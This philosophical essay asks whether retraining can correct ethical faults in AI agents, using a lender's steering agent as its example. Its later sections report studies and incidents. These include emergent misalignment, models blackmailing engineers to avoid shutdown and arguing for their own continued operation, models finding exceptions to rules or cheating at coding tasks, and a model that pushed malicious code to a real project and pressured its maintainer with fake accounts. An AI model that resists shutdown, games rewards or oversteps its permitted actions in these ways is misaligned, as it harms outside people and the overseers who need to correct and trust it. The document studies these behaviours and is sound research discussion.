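An output filter that blocks the 24% loan gives the lender conformity. Retraining might achieve more than that, and the lender could test for this with an unusual case. Suppose the 9% loan has a £100 arrangement fee, the 24% loan has no fee, and a confused customer wants to borrow £1,000 for a month. The 9% loan would cost her about £107.50 and the 24% loan about £20. An agent that had learned never to offer the 24% loan to confused people would advise her badly, but an agent guided by fair treatment would recommend that loan.

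It is much harder to test whether the agent accepts the norm for a reason. To do that, the agent would have to treat the customer's interests as the purpose of the norm, but an agent that had only learned to predict very well what raters call fair might pass the same test.

### Strawson's two attitudes

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, describes what seems to be missing when people only manage someone's conduct. He starts from how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. He calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, which respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show.

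Some excuses, such as "He didn't realise" and "He was pushed", make resentment inappropriate for a particular injury, but we still see the person as someone who owes us regard. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child", move us from what Strawson calls the participant attitude towards the objective attitude, in which we see the person as an object of social policy, someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We may fear or pity such a person, but we can't resent or forgive them. We can talk and even negotiate with them, but Strawson thinks we can only pretend to reason with them.

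All the engineers' tools seem to belong with the objective attitude. Strawson also helps explain why evidence that the tools work may not satisfy the critic. Some philosophers justified blame and punishment by their usefulness in regulating behaviour. Strawson doesn't deny that they are useful, but he thinks an account based only on usefulness leaves out something vital. Blaming someone means holding them to a demand for regard, and a person who only wanted to adjust their behaviour would not be making that demand. An engineer who reports that the steering has stopped is in a similar position.

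However, Strawson does not support the critic's claim that a model is beyond reasoning *because* causes fix what it does. He discusses determinism, roughly the view that everything that happens, including every human action, follows from earlier causes. If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, so it cannot explain why we resent some people and not others. We withdraw resentment because someone is deluded, acts compulsively, or has no moral sense. "The weights caused it" is therefore no better an argument than "his neurons caused it", and the critic has to name a capacity that the model lacks.

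Strawson also thinks the two attitudes can mix. We can look at normal adults objectively for a while, as relief from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity. A manager might change a commission scheme so that sales staff no longer gain from steering customers, and also tell the staff why steering is wrong. The new scheme doesn't prevent them from accepting the reason.

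### Bringing up children

Strawson admits that his contrast is crude, and gives raising young children as a case that straddles it. Children are still developing the capacity for the full range of human and moral attitudes, so parents have to compromise between the two attitudes, moving steadily towards the participant one. Punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult, and what Strawson calls "rehearsals" gradually turn into "true performances".

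When a father tells a two-year-old not to hit his sister because it hurts her, the boy probably responds mostly to his father's tone of voice. Four years later, the same words may work because he understands them. The sentence starts as training and becomes a reason, but this does not seem to happen at any particular moment, which suggests that there is no sharp line between changing someone by causes and correcting them by reasons.

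Strawson's other mixed case is the psychoanalyst, who suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient so that suspending them will become less necessary. The analyst uses the objective attitude to help the patient participate more fully in ordinary relationships. So even if a method treats its subject objectively, the subject may still come to act for reasons.

The comparison with models is limited. Parents can build on a child's affections, his capacity to be hurt, and his concern for what other people think of him, but it is disputed whether a model has anything similar. Good parents also hope that their child will one day be able to argue with them, whereas the lender may only want an agent that does as it is told. The example shows that causal training can lead some kinds of being to accept a norm, but it doesn't settle whether a model is one of them.

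### Moral enhancement

Philosophers have had a similar argument about adults. Moral enhancement means deliberately improving people's moral motives or conduct, and the dispute is mostly about doing this with drugs, genetic changes or other biological means. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that moral enhancement is urgently needed because technology is giving more people the power to cause enormous harm, and moral education will probably not be enough to prevent it.

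John Harris, a philosopher who supports most other kinds of biomedical enhancement, disagrees. He draws on the idea in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that God made people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He fears that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to fall, without which he thinks being able to do right is worthless.

Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962) is the most famous expression of this fear. Alex, a violent teenager, undergoes the Ludovico technique, in which doctors give him a drug that makes him feel sick while he watches violent films, until the mere thought of violence sickens him. The doctor in charge justifies the treatment by saying, "We are concerned only with cutting down crime" (quoted in *A Clockwork Orange (Modern Library #65)*, a blog essay on the book). According to Oxford University Press's blog (2012), the novel's central message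 lies in the doubts of the prison chaplain, who wonders if someone who freely chooses evil might be better than someone who has had "the good imposed upon him".

Michael Hauskeller has used a "Little Alex" thought experiment to argue against moral enhancement in general. Danaher (2018) criticises this argument in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*. But Alex is an odd example of enhancement, because after the treatment he still has violent impulses and sickness stops him from acting on them. According to *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, someone can lose the freedom to act on immoral motives while still having them. If moral enhancement means giving people better motives, as the philosopher Thomas Douglas has defined it, an intervention that only blocks bad acts is not moral enhancement.

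An output filter blocks bad acts in this way. The God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from committing atrocities, does the same. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends the machine on the grounds that it leaves people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restrictions. The lender can defend its filter in much the same way. If the customer gets the cheaper loan, the lender need not claim to have improved the agent.

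Persson and Savulescu's main reply to Harris about freedom is a dilemma. If people can be free even though causes determine what they do, enhancement only makes those causes lead to good conduct more often. If freedom requires that causes do not fully determine our choices, enhancement cannot fully determine them either. The first half seems too quick, because hypnosis also causes people to act, and someone who thinks that freedom and determinism are compatible still has to say how hypnosis differs from persuasion. Persson and Savulescu make a better point when they deny that enhanced people would be mindless robots. They expect enhanced people to act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and to find wrongdoing "impossible" only in the way that an honest person finds it impossible to steal from a friend.

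#### The biased judge

Harris objects to changing emotions directly, but not to drugs that improve people's reasoning and so correct their false beliefs. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, replies with the case of James, a judge who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that his emotional responses still bias him towards harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and a drug would reduce this bias.

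The drug gives James no new argument, but it removes something that stops him from acting on a principle he already accepts, that race should not affect his sentences. Douglas thinks such an intervention would make James freer. He contrasts it with one that gives someone a powerful urge to donate to charity, which might well reduce their freedom.

Harris also argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, so education and reasoning are the obvious remedy. Douglas answers that one can often change a mental state without correcting what caused it. A person who is afraid of spiders may have false beliefs about how poisonous they are, yet gradual exposure to increasingly spider-like things can reduce the fear without changing those beliefs. This is a counterexample to the idea that only reasons can remove a fault in someone's thinking.

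The cases of the judge and Alex suggest a way to sort different kinds of retraining. Li and colleagues found that models often condemned their own conduct afterwards. If the lender's agent also judges steering unfair when asked, and steers because of a habit it picked up from advertisements, then weakening the habit resembles giving James the drug. Training the agent to avoid any mention of 24% is more like the Ludovico technique. The comparison with James is imperfect because he knows about his bias and can decide for himself whether to take the drug, whereas nobody asks the agent. Small children aren't asked whether they want discipline either, yet Douglas counts early discipline as a plausible case of moral improvement that does not work by improving the child's beliefs or reasoning.

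#### Changes for the worse

Douglas takes Harris's worry about moral decline most seriously. The same emotion can be good in one setting and bad in another. Strong sympathy for victims helps a charity worker but may make a judge less impartial. People can also be wrong about what counts as an improvement. Heinrich Himmler thought that morality required him to suppress sympathy for Jews, and researchers later used electrical brain stimulation in attempts to "cure" homosexuality. Douglas concludes that changing emotions directly is sometimes wrong, but that nobody has shown it usually makes people worse.

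Correcting a system by reasons has a real advantage over changing it by causes. Someone you try to argue into cruelty may notice that the argument is bad, but a drug or a training algorithm gives no such opportunity. A salesman can refuse when his employer asks him to exploit confused customers, while an AI agent retrained to do so may not resist. This is a reason to check carefully what developers train into a model, but it isn't evidence that training can't improve a model's behaviour.

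### Reasons-responsiveness and ownership

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give a more exact account of when conduct belongs to an agent in the way moral responsibility requires. They hold that the mechanism, meaning the process that actually leads to the action, must respond to reasons and be the agent's own.

Responding to reasons involves recognising them and acting on them. For Fischer and Ravizza, an agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. They set a weaker condition for acting. The mechanism that produces the agent's action must be capable of leading the agent to act on a good reason to do otherwise, but it need not do so every time, because then weak-willed people would not be responsible for anything.

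This account distinguishes the intervention on Alex from the one on the judge, though neither works by persuasion. Alex's nausea damages his ability to act on reasons, because it stops him from fighting even when he has an excellent reason to, such as defending himself. The judge's drug helps him act on reasons by making his sentencing respond better to the facts of each case.

Ownership depends on history. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means coming to see themselves, on suitable evidence, as the source of what they do and as fair targets for other people's reactions. Children usually learn this view partly because adults treat them as if it were true. The condition is meant to deal with manipulation. If a scientist secretly implanted a new way of making decisions in someone's brain, it would not yet be that person's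 own, however well it responded to reasons.

The lender can test for responsiveness by varying the facts, as with the arrangement fee. Ownership is harder to establish, because retraining looks a lot like secret implantation, and if the agent writes "I take responsibility for my advice", that may be only because its training text contained many such sentences. But the scientist already had their own way of making decisions, which a model lacks until training gives it one. Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility depends on history at all, so failing this condition would not show that an agent cannot act for reasons.

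### Reasons that work by changing weights

It is tempting to think that retraining a model changes it by causes, while explaining something to it gives it reasons. But developers can retrain a model on explanations, and they can give it written orders without explaining anything:

| | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reward answers that raters judge fair | Train on text about why a confused borrower needs patient advice |
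| Written instructions | "Do not offer the 24% loan to anyone who qualifies for 9%" | "Confused customers cannot easily protect themselves, so make sure they know about the cheaper loan" |

Both kinds of retraining change the model's weights, and both kinds of written instruction also cause it to compute a different answer. People change through causes too. When a colleague explains to the salesman why steering is unfair, the explanation must change something in his brain, because otherwise he would not remember it the next day.

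Explaining causes change too, so "retraining only causes change" is a weak objection. A reason differs from other causes in that its content has to produce the effect. If the salesman stops steering only because his colleague's shouting frightened him, he heard a reason but did not act on it. The drug that James the judge took gave him no reasons, but he acted on reasons better afterwards.

Developers can investigate this in models. They could train one copy of the agent on good explanations and another on explanations of the same length that make no sense. If both copies behave equally well in new situations, the content of the explanations probably had no effect. If only the first copy handles the arrangement fee correctly, the content had some effect. Such experiments therefore provide evidence on a question that can look purely philosophical.

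They would not satisfy a critic who thinks that a model processes sentences about fairness without understanding them, so that nothing it does counts as acting for a reason. But this is an objection to the model, and it would apply equally if the lender explained itself in every conversation and never retrained the model.

### Whether a system without experience can be a moral agent

Many philosophers think that only a conscious being can be a moral agent. They usually mean phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, collects several versions of this view. Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" that cannot respond to reasons because they feel nothing. Rodogno thinks that nobody can understand moral wrongness without experiencing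 moral emotions.

Semler disagrees. She argues that a being could have all the capacities that moral agency plausibly requires (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) without consciousness. For example, a woman who believes that Switzerland is a country packs her passport for a trip to Zurich, though there is nothing it is like to hold that belief. Someone who has never lost anybody can still have the concept of grief. Rodogno argues that a blind person who identified colours with a device could not fully grasp how colours connect with moods. Semler replies that this sets the standard for having a concept too high, and that a blind person can learn that people find blue calming.

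These examples are good evidence that someone can have a concept without the particular experience that usually goes with it, but weaker evidence about a being that has never experienced anything. This is because the person who has not grieved has presumably been sad, and the blind person knows what it is like to be calm. Semler may still be right, but her opponents can reasonably say that a moral concept needs some connection to feeling, even if no single feeling is necessary.

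In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defends the functional view that moral agency depends on what a system can do. An entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. List thinks some companies meet these conditions. A well-organised company can decide at the corporate level that a practice is impermissible and then end it, and outsiders can challenge its conduct and ask for its reasons. He sees no barrier in principle to an AI system doing the same, though he does not claim that any existing system does.

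One objection is that perhaps we can reason with a company only because we can reason with its staff, and an AI system has no staff. List answers that what matters is whether the whole entity responds to reasons, and that different mechanisms could achieve this. This is a fair reply about what is possible, but it means that companies provide little evidence that machines can respond to reasons.

#### What each view implies for the mismatch argument

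If a system without experience cannot be a moral agent, and the lender's agent has no experience, then it has no moral reasons of its own that retraining could fail to address. There may be nothing in it to correct except its behaviour, which engineers can change. People would be right to take the objective attitude towards it, as they do towards a faulty lift. The steering would still be an ethical matter, because someone built and used a system that exploits customers. But the complaint that retraining does not treat the agent as a moral agent would lose its force, so scepticism about AI agency weakens this version of the mismatch argument.

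Semler gives a reason to still care how such a system works. She imagines an oracle that has usually made the right decision, though no one can identify how. Even someone who cared only about results might hesitate to rely on it for the next decision. The lender likewise has a practical reason to prefer an agent whose advice follows the customer's interests over one that happens to avoid certain phrases.

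If the functional view is right, some AI systems could become moral agents, and correcting one might involve more than changing its behaviour. But List expects engineers to create the capacities that moral agency requires. They could program moral constraints directly, or train a system on many examples of moral decisions. He thinks it is easier to check in advance whether a system with programmed constraints will comply, but that training may capture human moral judgement better. On his view, training is therefore one way a system might come to respond to moral reasons.

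The mismatch argument succeeds here only if a model is enough of an agent to need correcting by reasons, yet no training could make it respond to reasons any better. That is hard to defend, because whatever responsiveness the model has came from training. One can still defend the weaker claim that some retraining bypasses or damages a system's ability to respond to reasons, as the Ludovico technique did to Alex's. Whether a particular piece of retraining does this depends on its effects.

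### Whether altering a system's values could wrong it

The worry so far has been that retraining does too little, but it might do too much if an AI system had moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for its own sake. Moral status is different from moral agency. A newborn baby has moral status but is not yet a moral agent, and a machine without feelings might conceivably be a moral agent without moral status.

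In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that there is a moderately strong tension between making AI systems safe for us and treating them well, if they can be treated well or badly at all. Many safety measures involve constraining a system, watching it, deceiving it in tests, or altering it, and doing these things to humans would raise serious ethical questions. In its literature review *AI Welfare*, MINT Lab considers identifying this tension the sharpest conceptual contribution of recent work.

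Suppose the lender secretly drugged a salesman's coffee and he lost his urge to exploit confused customers. His values might improve, but he could reasonably complain, because his employer could have talked to him. Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, explains part of what is wrong here. She argues that taking Strawson's objective attitude towards someone is itself a moral act, because it changes their standing and reduces their power to answer for themselves. Doing this without good reason wrongs them. But she doesn't think the attitude is always bad, since it can protect people from blame for things they could not control.

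It is unclear how much of this applies to a model. The salesman had settled values before anyone drugged him, and had presumably built friendships and plans around them. A model in the middle of training may have no settled values to lose. Developers also cannot leave it with its natural values, because it has no values until some training produces them. In this respect early training is more like bringing up a child than drugging an adult. The complaint would be stronger for a finished system that had stable preferences, acted on them, and objected to losing them. Even then, people would have to decide how much weight to give an objection produced by earlier training, though upbringing produces many human objections too.

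*AI Welfare Risks*, summarised by its author on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare, and that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could harm them. If so, the lender could not avoid the problem by using a filter instead of retraining, since a filter also restricts the agent. MINT Lab cites estimates of at least a 4.5% probability that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50% by 2050. These figures are very uncertain, but high enough that developers should not assume the question will never arise.

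Even if the lender's agent did have moral status, its interests would not automatically outweigh those of its customers. Douglas notes that we should prevent a murder even though this limits the murderer's freedom, and a borrower paying 24% for no good reason has a claim too. But if the agent had moral status, the lender would have to consider whether a gentler method would work, such as giving the agent a reason to stop and seeing whether it did. At present, a developer who skips that step saves some time and probably wrongs nobody.

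## What retraining does to behaviour judged by ethical standards

If the transfer premise is true, retraining should not work on ethical faults. On a strict reading, the lender's agent will keep steering confused customers towards the 24% loan however its engineers retrain it. On a milder reading, they can remove the symptom (steering in the situations they test) but not the disposition (the tendency to steer in other situations too). Researchers have run quite a few experiments that bear on both readings, most of them on generalisation, the carrying over of trained behaviour to situations unlike those in the training data.

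### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant gives users insecure code without warning them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 such examples are enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment here means a lasting tendency to act against the intentions or values a system is meant to serve. When they fine-tuned models on the same code presented as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

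A program that scans code for security flaws would flag both sets of examples equally. But giving a hidden flaw to someone who trusts you is wrong, while giving one to a teacher who asked for it is helpful, and the models' later behaviour followed that difference. So the effects of fine-tuning seem to depend at least partly on ethical norms.

The two sets also differ technically, because a teacher who asks for flawed code gets what they required and an ordinary user does not. But this difference would not explain the model's answers about dictators, since missing a requirement does not usually make a programmer more malicious.

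The follow-up studies mostly explain the effect by the characters a model learns in pretraining, when it trains on text by and about all sorts of people and learns to write like any of them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the idea that secretly insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards such characters in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on a pattern in the model's internal activity that was present before any fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been trained on the insecure code raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

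Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers with the same content did. Perhaps a model has to be trained to answer as a villain, and training on text about villains is not enough.

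This makes it risky to treat technical and ethical faults as separate problems. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied models fine-tuned on six kinds of narrowly harmful data, including risky financial advice. If the lender fine-tuned its agent on transcripts of its pushiest salespeople, the agent might pick up worse behaviour than steering. Narrowly harmful training does not always cause broader misalignment, though. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded an open model for answering harmful requests or for cheating at coding tasks, and its rate of extreme emergent misalignment stayed near zero.

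The experiments also don't show that the models understood why deceiving a user is wrong. A model could learn to recognise deception from cues that often accompany it, without understanding what makes it wrong.

### Teaching Claude why

Emergent misalignment shows that training can make a model's conduct worse. The most detailed attempt to improve conduct through training is Anthropic's, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the company had found that models from several developers sometimes acted in seriously unethical ways in fictional tests. For example, a model working as a company's email agent might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's own Claude 4 models did this too, and the company tried to train the behaviour out.

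They think the main cause was a gap in the earlier training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the tests gave the model tools, a job and a goal. They suggest that the model treated this unfamiliar setting as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

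The engineers first tried fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on examples of ethical behaviour in situations similar to the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not act unethically. After this training, the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

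The researchers then produced new transcripts by adding instructions to the system prompt, such as a statement that the model is deeply opposed to deception, and deleted those instructions before training. As in the earlier transcripts, the model resisted the temptation, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. The best version of this method cut misconduct to about 3%.

In the last dataset in this series, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. The user asks for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution. These conversations look very little like the tests, because the model has no tools and faces no temptation of its own.

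| Additional training | Approximate amount | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with refusals and ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice therefore worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

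Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents instead of conversations. They trained a base model on invented articles about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. Many of the stories just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly and setting sensible boundaries, and none were about blackmail. On the blackmail test alone, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The starting rate was probably high because a base model has had much less training in good behaviour than Sonnet 4. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

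Blackmail is a clear ethical fault, and ordinary retraining removed most of it, so the strict reading of the transfer premise is false, at least for conduct in tests like these. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a finite set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others, so the milder reading remains.

### How a fix can hide a fault

A test scenario is useful because it represents many situations that nobody has tested. If a model blackmails an engineer in one story, it may well do something equally bad in another. But if engineers train it on thousands of variations of that story, it might learn to pass through a rule as narrow as "never mention an executive's affair". The developer could then infer very little from its score about its behaviour in other situations, where the danger would remain.

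Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the tests lowered misconduct on those tests but not on separate audits that the engineers had held back. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on near-copies, had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick users have found for getting round a model's rules.

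The lender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose all its test customers show their confusion by saying "I don't understand the interest". After training on thousands of similar conversations, the agent explains both loans to anyone who says this. The lender reports that the steering has stopped, but a customer who hides his confusion by agreeing with everything still hears mostly about the 24% loan.

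Technical faults can survive retraining too. If the engineers trained and tested the agent only on dates in April, it might still misread dates in June. But they can test the agent on every date in the calendar in an afternoon, whereas nobody can list all the ways of being confused. It is therefore harder to find out whether a fix has worked when the behaviour is judged by an ethical norm, even if the fix is no less likely to work.

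Testing on several measures at once seems to help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero if any one of them did not improve.

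For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. The gains did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve.

Of the ten faults, hallucination, which here means making claims that a given source does not support, is fairly close to a technical fault, while social bias, deception and seeking power for its own sake are closer to ethical ones. Retraining did not succeed on one kind and fail on the other, as we would expect if technical remedies could not correct ethical faults.

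The improvements were often far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, that version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the gains would last through extensive further training.

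### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can work better than only showing it good actions. If so, training may do more than attach a response to a situation. Their comparisons don't settle this. The transcripts that reduced misconduct to 3% contained more ethical reasoning than those that reduced it to 15%, but the first set also came from a better-instructed model and may have been better in other ways.

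The advice dataset raises the same difficulty. In the last step of its production, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model's misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. But the original answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so many of them presumably gave reasons too. The rewriting may have improved those reasons or something else about the answers.

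#### A neutral sentence

An experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, helps to separate these possibilities. It studied the trivial habit of putting the final answer in a box. They trained a small model on boxed answers to mathematics questions and checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

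When trained on examples alone, the model boxed its final answer 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always does this, the rate was 94.5%. A sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems still raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Other neutral sentences helped less, and one raised the rate only to 21.5%.

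More than half the benefit in this experiment could therefore come from a sentence with no relevant content, which is a good reason to be cautious about the Anthropic results. However, the experiment has little to do with ethics. The sentence about boxes states a policy without giving any reason, and there isn't really a good reason to put a gift idea in a box.

de la Fuente and Conmy's test on animal welfare is closer. They trained a small model on advice about food, clothing, pests and pets. In one version, the answers appealed to animals' suffering. In another, they made the same practical recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, the model that had seen the appeals to suffering showed more concern for animals. The content of the reasons clearly mattered here, although the scores measured the concern that the model expressed in its answers, and a model that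 has read a lot about suffering can be expected to mention it.

Training on reasons evidently strengthens a value, whether or not the reasons are good. De la Fuente and Conmy used the same method to strengthen a bad value, training a model to argue for its own continued operation. The effect was strongest when the training answers gave the most explicit reasons. In one test, the model played a university's help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university continue running it.

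#### Two reasons for liking the same cheese

The best evidence that reasons affect generalisation comes from an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used two copies of a base model, each trained on documents about why it prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. In one copy's documents the reason was that the preferred cheeses are affordable, and in the other's it was that they are American. Both copies were then fine-tuned in the same way on the same conversations about cheese.

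After identical fine-tuning, the copy that had read documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents must have made the difference, and the two copies seem to have learned the same behaviour for different reasons.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then applied the method to agents that harm people or leak data to avoid replacement. Their documents explained, among other things, why fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Combining these documents with fine-tuning on simple conversations cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written reasoning, reduced it to 48% and 14%. But with far more examples, fine-tuning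 alone matched the combined method in the second model.

They also compared three versions of the document setting out the model's rules. One gave only five rules, another added explanations, and a third instead added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Explanations and subrules both improved on the bare rules, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to excuse the harm it is about to do. In one model this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Explanations may help partly by clarifying what a rule covers, but these figures suggest that they also have an effect that extra detail does not.

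Khursheed and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One constitution gave no reasons, one said the model should follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one based the other rules on loyalty to America. The resulting models behaved much alike.

The third constitution in Khursheed and colleagues' study justified avoiding serious harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That is a poor reason not to hurt people, and a model that accepted it could ignore the rule whenever nobody would find out. The study also trained only one model on each constitution. Its result is a useful warning that adding just any reason may achieve nothing, but it is little evidence of what good reasons would do.

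The content of reasons can probably shape what a model learns. It is still unclear how much of Anthropic's improvement from 15% to 3% came from the reasons.

### Pressure and further training

A salesman who is fair to confused customers only until someone suggests otherwise is not strongly disposed to be fair. Researchers have tested trained models for the same weakness by putting pressure on the behaviour and by training the models on something else.

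Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Part of the reward came from another model's rating of the player's moral reasoning. Singh also tested the models on short stories with four possible actions, adding text that told them to adopt an amoral persona. The actions had scores for harm, deception and similar features, with higher scores for worse actions. In the largest model, with 27 billion weights, the personas raised the average score by 0.162 before the moral training and by 0.031 after it.

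In a larger test, Singh also showed models some of these personas during training. A model trained with the moral reward then resisted them well. A control model that had the same exposure but got random rewards did about as badly as a model with no training, so the moral content of the reward seems to have mattered. In the first test, however, rewarding moral actions worked as well as rewarding moral reasoning.

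Role-play instructions could still make the trained model behave worse. When the instructions told it to be a particular scheming character from a television series, its score rose from 0.032 to 0.125. Oddly, the training also lowered the model's accuracy on a standard test of ethical judgement from 78% to 66.5%, even though the model chose better actions under pressure. These actions were only choices in a story, and Singh did not check the moral ratings against human judgements. Even so, the result is another reason not to judge a model's conduct by its answers about ethics.

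#### Rewarding the opposite behaviour

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on their constitutions, then rewarded it for breaking the rule against causing harm. The model received the reward when it answered harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as mathematics problems.

The original model, which had no constitution, gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. Training in good character delayed the change in the models with constitutions, which had reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original.

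The models differed mainly in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. The models with constitutions had retained the rules but had become good at finding exceptions to them.

Some of the good behaviour survived. A measure of lying rose in the original model but barely moved in the models with constitutions. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating at coding tasks, and the models with constitutions learned to cheat. On written tasks unlike the coding ones, they cheated only about half as often as the original. This was an artificial test on a single fairly small model, and few developers would deliberately reward harmful answers. But developers do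 sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, as OpenAI did when user ratings made GPT-4o more flattering.

#### Harmless training

Further training can undo much of a fix, even when that training is unrelated to ethics. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had made less willing to harm people, and trained them further on ordinary questions. The model that had been trained only on conversations lost as much as 88% of its improvement, while the one that had also been trained on the explanatory documents lost at most 39%. They ran the experiment only once, so the exact figures may change if it is repeated, but the gap between the two models is large.

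If the lender stopped its agent from steering in March and retrained it in June to handle mortgage forms, it would need to repeat the fairness tests, and it should repeat the date tests too. In the same study, the training against misconduct lowered a model's accuracy on science questions, and the later harmless training restored it.

### What a model says and what it does

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer a disposition from a limited number of tests. An incident in July 2026 shows why it is unreliable to simply ask a model whether it thinks an action is wrong instead.

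The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual safeguards against misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was not involved in the exercise, but the model described its targets as "personas".

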